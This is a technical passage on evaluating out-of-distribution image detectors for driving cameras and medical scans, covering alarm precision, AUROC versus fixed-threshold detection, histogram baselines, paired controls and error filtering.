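Developers should not use the final OOD test images to choose the encoder, the score or the threshold. If they have several kinds of OOD image, they can use some kinds for these choices and keep the others for the test.

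### How many alarms are correct?

Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images flags 5% of the other 9,900, producing 495 false alarms. Keser and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 16% for real road obstacles. At that rate, the detector catches 84 of the 100 OOD images, so only 84 of its 579 alarms, or about 14.5%, are correct.

In general, if a share π of the images is OOD, the detector catches a share d of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the ID images, then

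share of correct alarms = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this formula to other cases. The last two rows assume that ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| OOD among 10,000 images | ID images accepted | False alarms | OOD images caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 95% | 250 | 4,200 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 95% | 495 | 84 | 14.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 500 | 8 | 1.7% |
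| 100 | 99% | 99 | 62 | 38.6% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 10 | 33 | 76.7% |

The first row resembles a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, where nearly every alarm is correct. When OOD images are rare, a much smaller share of the same detector's alarms is correct. A stricter threshold raises that share, but at 99.9% the detector misses two thirds of the OOD images.

Whether it is acceptable for only 14.5% of alarms to be correct depends on what an alarm triggers. A clinic might accept reading 579 images by hand to find 84 that its software can't handle. A car that braked hard at 495 false alarms would be dangerous, so it would need a milder response to a single alarm, such as easing off the accelerator.

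### An hour of driving

At 10 frames a second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour. A 5% false-alarm rate means 1,800 flagged frames an hour on roads with nothing unusual on them.

These 1,800 frames amount to far fewer separate alarms, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. A car moving at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres between frames. If low sun or an odd-looking lorry pushes one frame over the threshold, it will probably do the same to the next. If each such cause lasts three seconds, the 1,800 frames form 60 episodes, or one a minute.

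A common idea is to raise an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row, but how much this helps depends on whether false alarms are independent between frames. If they were, three in a row would have a probability of 0.05³ = 0.0125%, and requiring three would leave only about 4.5 false alarms an hour. If they came in three-second episodes, all 60 episodes an hour would still trigger an alarm. The rule would then remove only isolated flickers, and it would delay every true alarm by a fifth of a second.

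Misses also persist from frame to frame. A detector that accepts 16% of obstacle frames may miss the same few boxes in every frame and catch the others every time, so checking a second frame of the same box gives less protection than the percentage suggests. A more useful road test would report false-alarm episodes per hour and each obstacle's distance at the first alarm. This requires continuous recordings, and Shoeb and colleagues call for new data sets that include movement over time.

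Dependence between images also reduces the amount of evidence in a test. The 36,000 frames from an hour of driving amount to far fewer independent examples, and 200 slices of one CT scan provide little evidence about other patients. To estimate the margin of error, a developer should resample whole drives or patients, because resampling single images makes the estimated margin too small.

### When AUROC looks better than the alarm

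Prangon, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities*, measured both AUROC and detection at a fixed threshold. They trained a small convolutional network on kidney CT and brain MRI, froze it, and tested whether it could flag chest X-rays, which it had never processed. A second small classifier learned to tell CT from MRI using the frozen features. Two of the three anomaly scores come from that classifier's outputs, and the third, Mahalanobis distance, comes from the features. The last column gives the share of X-rays flagged at the threshold that accepts 95% of the CT and MRI images.

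| Score | AUROC | X-rays detected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.9008 | 65.8% |
| Energy (from the class outputs) | 0.8741 | 57.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9998 | 100.0% |

The detector missed a third of the X-rays despite an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC and the miss rate rank the three scores in the same order, so a developer could have used AUROC to choose the best one. But AUROC would have misled a developer who had only the highest class probability and wanted to know whether it was good enough.

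Such a gap is to be expected. If ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.90 means detecting only about 57% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting 95% of them at that rate requires an AUROC of 0.99. With real scores, the detection rate for a given AUROC can be higher or lower than this. In Keser and colleagues' tests, one CLIP encoder had the same AUROC on real and painted-in objects, but its miss rate was more than twice as high on the painted-in ones.

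The Mahalanobis distance achieved its perfect result on a very far shift, using a network that is not a foundation model. Each type of image also came from a separate public collection. None of the collections includes patient identifiers, so Prangon and colleagues could not guarantee that each patient's images stayed in one group.

### Separate shifts and simple baselines

A single detection rate for all OOD images can hide poor detection of one kind of shift. Suppose 900 of 1,000 OOD test scans show the wrong organ and 100 show an unseen disease. A detector that catches every wrong-organ scan but only 20 of the diseased scans has an overall detection rate of 92%. Evaluations should therefore report a separate detection rate for each kind of shift, at the same threshold.

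*Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) presents 13 such tests. In the CT tests, a detector had to distinguish chest scans with lung nodules from scans made on other scanners, scans of COVID-19 patients, and scans of the liver or head. The MRI tests used brain scans with a tumour of the hearing nerve as ID data. Both sets of tests also included synthetic damage, such as motion blur in the MRI scans.

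They compared six published methods with a baseline that uses no neural network. The baseline divides the brightness scale into ranges and computes the share of a scan's voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in each. These shares form a vector, which PCA can shorten. The scan's score is the Mahalanobis distance of its vector from those of the training scans.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID scans, the histogram baseline accepted 25% of the OOD scans, averaged over the tests. The best method designed for 3D segmentation accepted 31%, and the best of the other methods accepted 59%. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) reports that the histogram approach placed second in the whole-scan track of a 2022 medical OOD competition.

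Shuffling a scan's voxels doesn't change its histogram, so the baseline can't recognise an organ's shape. Small lesions also barely change the histogram. A nodule 1 cm across occupies about 0.5 cm³, or 0.002% of a scan that covers a cube with 30 cm sides. When this baseline does well on a test, the ID and OOD scans must differ in overall brightness or contrast. A foundation model that does equally well on that test may be using the same difference, so its result is weak evidence that it recognises disease.

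The comparison supports including the histogram baseline in every medical test, especially since it takes almost no compute. It doesn't show that histograms would beat a foundation model, because none of the six methods used one. On several tests the baseline accepted no OOD scans, so on the remaining tests it accepted more than 25% of them on average. A foundation model could improve most on the baseline in those harder tests.

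### The same camera without the novelty

A stronger control keeps the acquisition fixed and changes only the content. For one of their MRI tests, Vasiliuk and colleagues kept only the glioblastoma scans made with contrast agent on the same scanner model as the ID scans. They couldn't do this for healthy brains, which were scanned without contrast agent on other manufacturers' machines. Those differences, rather than the missing tumour, might trigger an alarm.

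To test a detector for driving images, a team can film a street, put a box on it, and film it again from the same car. If the frame with the box gets the higher out-of-distribution score in nearly every pair, the detector responds to the box. Keser and colleagues' test on Lost and Found had no such pairs, so it remains unclear whether the detector responded to the objects on the road or to other differences between the images.

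The collections should also match in resolution and file compression. JPEG compression leaves faint square blocks in an image, and a detector could use them to separate two collections regardless of what the images show. The developer should resize and compress all test images in the same way, to match the quality of the worst collection. As a quick check, the developer can compress only the ID images and run the detector again. If the share of flagged images jumps from 5% to 40%, the detector is reacting to the compression. However, a resolution low enough for every collection may erase the small lesions that the test was meant to include.

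Sometimes the novel feature can be removed from an image. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, sorted skin photographs by whether a ruler was visible and breast ultrasound images by whether annotations had been added. They trained classifiers on the images without rulers or annotations and used the 478 images with them as OOD. They also made a copy of each OOD image, covering the ruler or annotations with a patch from the same image and smoothing the edges. They avoided generative models, which might have added unfamiliar traces or changed the correct diagnosis.

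Anthony and Kamnitsas used the pairs to see how the marks affected the diagnosis, but the same pairs could test a detector. If the score stays high after the ruler is removed, something else caused the alarm. A developer would also need to patch a few images that never had a ruler, to check whether the detector reacts to the editing itself.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong diagnoses

A detector that is excellent at finding unfamiliar images can still be poor at finding wrong answers. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested 16 scores on both tasks. The AUROCs below are for three of those scores, averaged over five training runs of a ResNet-18. "Marks" means separating images with a ruler or annotation from those without, and "errors" means separating wrong diagnoses from correct ones. DICE changes how the network computes its class outputs. The settings for DICE were optimised on OOD images, so its results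 are an upper bound.

| Score | Skin, marks | Skin, errors | Breast, marks | Breast, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 49.3% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 66.3% |
| DICE | 68.5% | 67.8% | 58.0% | 70.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.9% | 62.1% | 77.1% | 52.7% |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better than the highest class probability at detecting the marks. For detecting errors on breast images, it was nearly useless, while the highest class probability had some value. Only about 140 unmarked skin images and about 55 breast images were left for testing, so the difference on skin errors is too small to mean much. A second network, VGG16, gave the same overall pattern.

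Confidence fails to detect the marks because a ruler doesn't always make a classifier less certain. The ruler can resemble a brightness pattern that the network has learned to associate with a diagnosis, which raises the class probability. Distance, however, can flag a photograph for containing a ruler even when the lesion is easy to diagnose, and it can miss an ambiguous lesion in an ordinary photograph.

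Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found the same advantage for confidence when they predicted a classifier's errors on chest X-rays. But *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that the performance of some confidence scores varied drastically between OOD tasks.

Measuring errors alone can also mislead. When Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded VGG16's low-confidence predictions, accuracy improved. But among the remaining images with a ruler or annotation, a larger share were classified correctly only because of that mark, since removing it changed the diagnosis. A test that only counts correct answers would count these predictions as successes, although they could become errors in a hospital that uses rulers differently.

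One study recommends using both kinds of score. Its test first discarded images with a large Mahalanobis distance, then those with a low class probability. The remaining predictions were more accurate and included fewer marked images, but the system rejected more images overall. If each filter wrongly flags 5% of ID images independently, together they flag 9.75%. Keeping the total near 5% means limiting each filter to about 2.5%, which lowers its detection rate. The developer should set the two thresholds together on the reserved images, because the filters may flag some of the same images.

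These experiments used the classifier's own features. Features from a separate foundation model seem even less likely to predict the classifier's errors, since they contain no information about where the classifier separates one diagnosis from another. A developer can check this by comparing the monitored system's error rates on flagged and accepted images, separately for each shift. If the system is wrong on 12% of flagged images and 11% of accepted ones, the alarms are almost useless for predicting its mistakes.

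### Filtering Indian street scenes

Keser and colleagues tested whether their driving detector can predict segmentation errors. They ran three Cityscapes-trained segmentation networks on street scenes from India. The detector, a normalizing flow on Grounding DINO's features, ranked the Indian images by their similarity to Cityscapes, and they kept the most similar 75%, 50% or 25%. The table gives the intersection over union between predicted and true areas, averaged over classes (mIoU).

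| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

All three networks improved at every step, although the detector had no access to any of them. Random selection would have left the scores roughly unchanged, so the ranking carries some information about errors.

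However, the filter had to discard three quarters of the images to raise ResNet-50's mIoU by 5.8 points. If mIoU were a simple average over images, which is only roughly true, the discarded images would score about 41.7, less than 8 points below those kept. Most of the discarded images were therefore not much worse than the rest. Keeping a quarter of the images instead of half did not improve mean class accuracy for two of the three networks. For ResNet-101, for example, it went from 66.54% to 66.42%.

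The experiment also doesn't use the alarm threshold from the detection tests. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes frames, the same encoder and flow accepted almost none of the Indian images, so the alarm would sound constantly in India. Keeping the best quarter of the Indian images requires a much looser threshold, which a carmaker could choose only after collecting such images.

The main comparison also lacks a filter based on the segmentation network's own confidence. Such a filter could rank images by the average entropy of the class probabilities, which the network already computes. In the medical tests, confidence was the better predictor of errors. If a confidence filter also raised mIoU to at least 49 on a quarter of the Indian images, this experiment would give a carmaker no reason to run a second large network. Ranking the images by their true segmentation quality would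 show the best result any filter could achieve.

Keser and colleagues expect larger gains on a mixture of German and Indian scenes. That seems likely, but a filter could achieve those gains just by removing the Indian images, without distinguishing easy streets from hard ones within either country. They also acknowledge that discarding an image assumes a perfect handover to a perfect backup driver. A real car would still have to act during the three quarters of frames that the filter rejects, and the mIoU of the remaining quarter excludes any failures in those frames.
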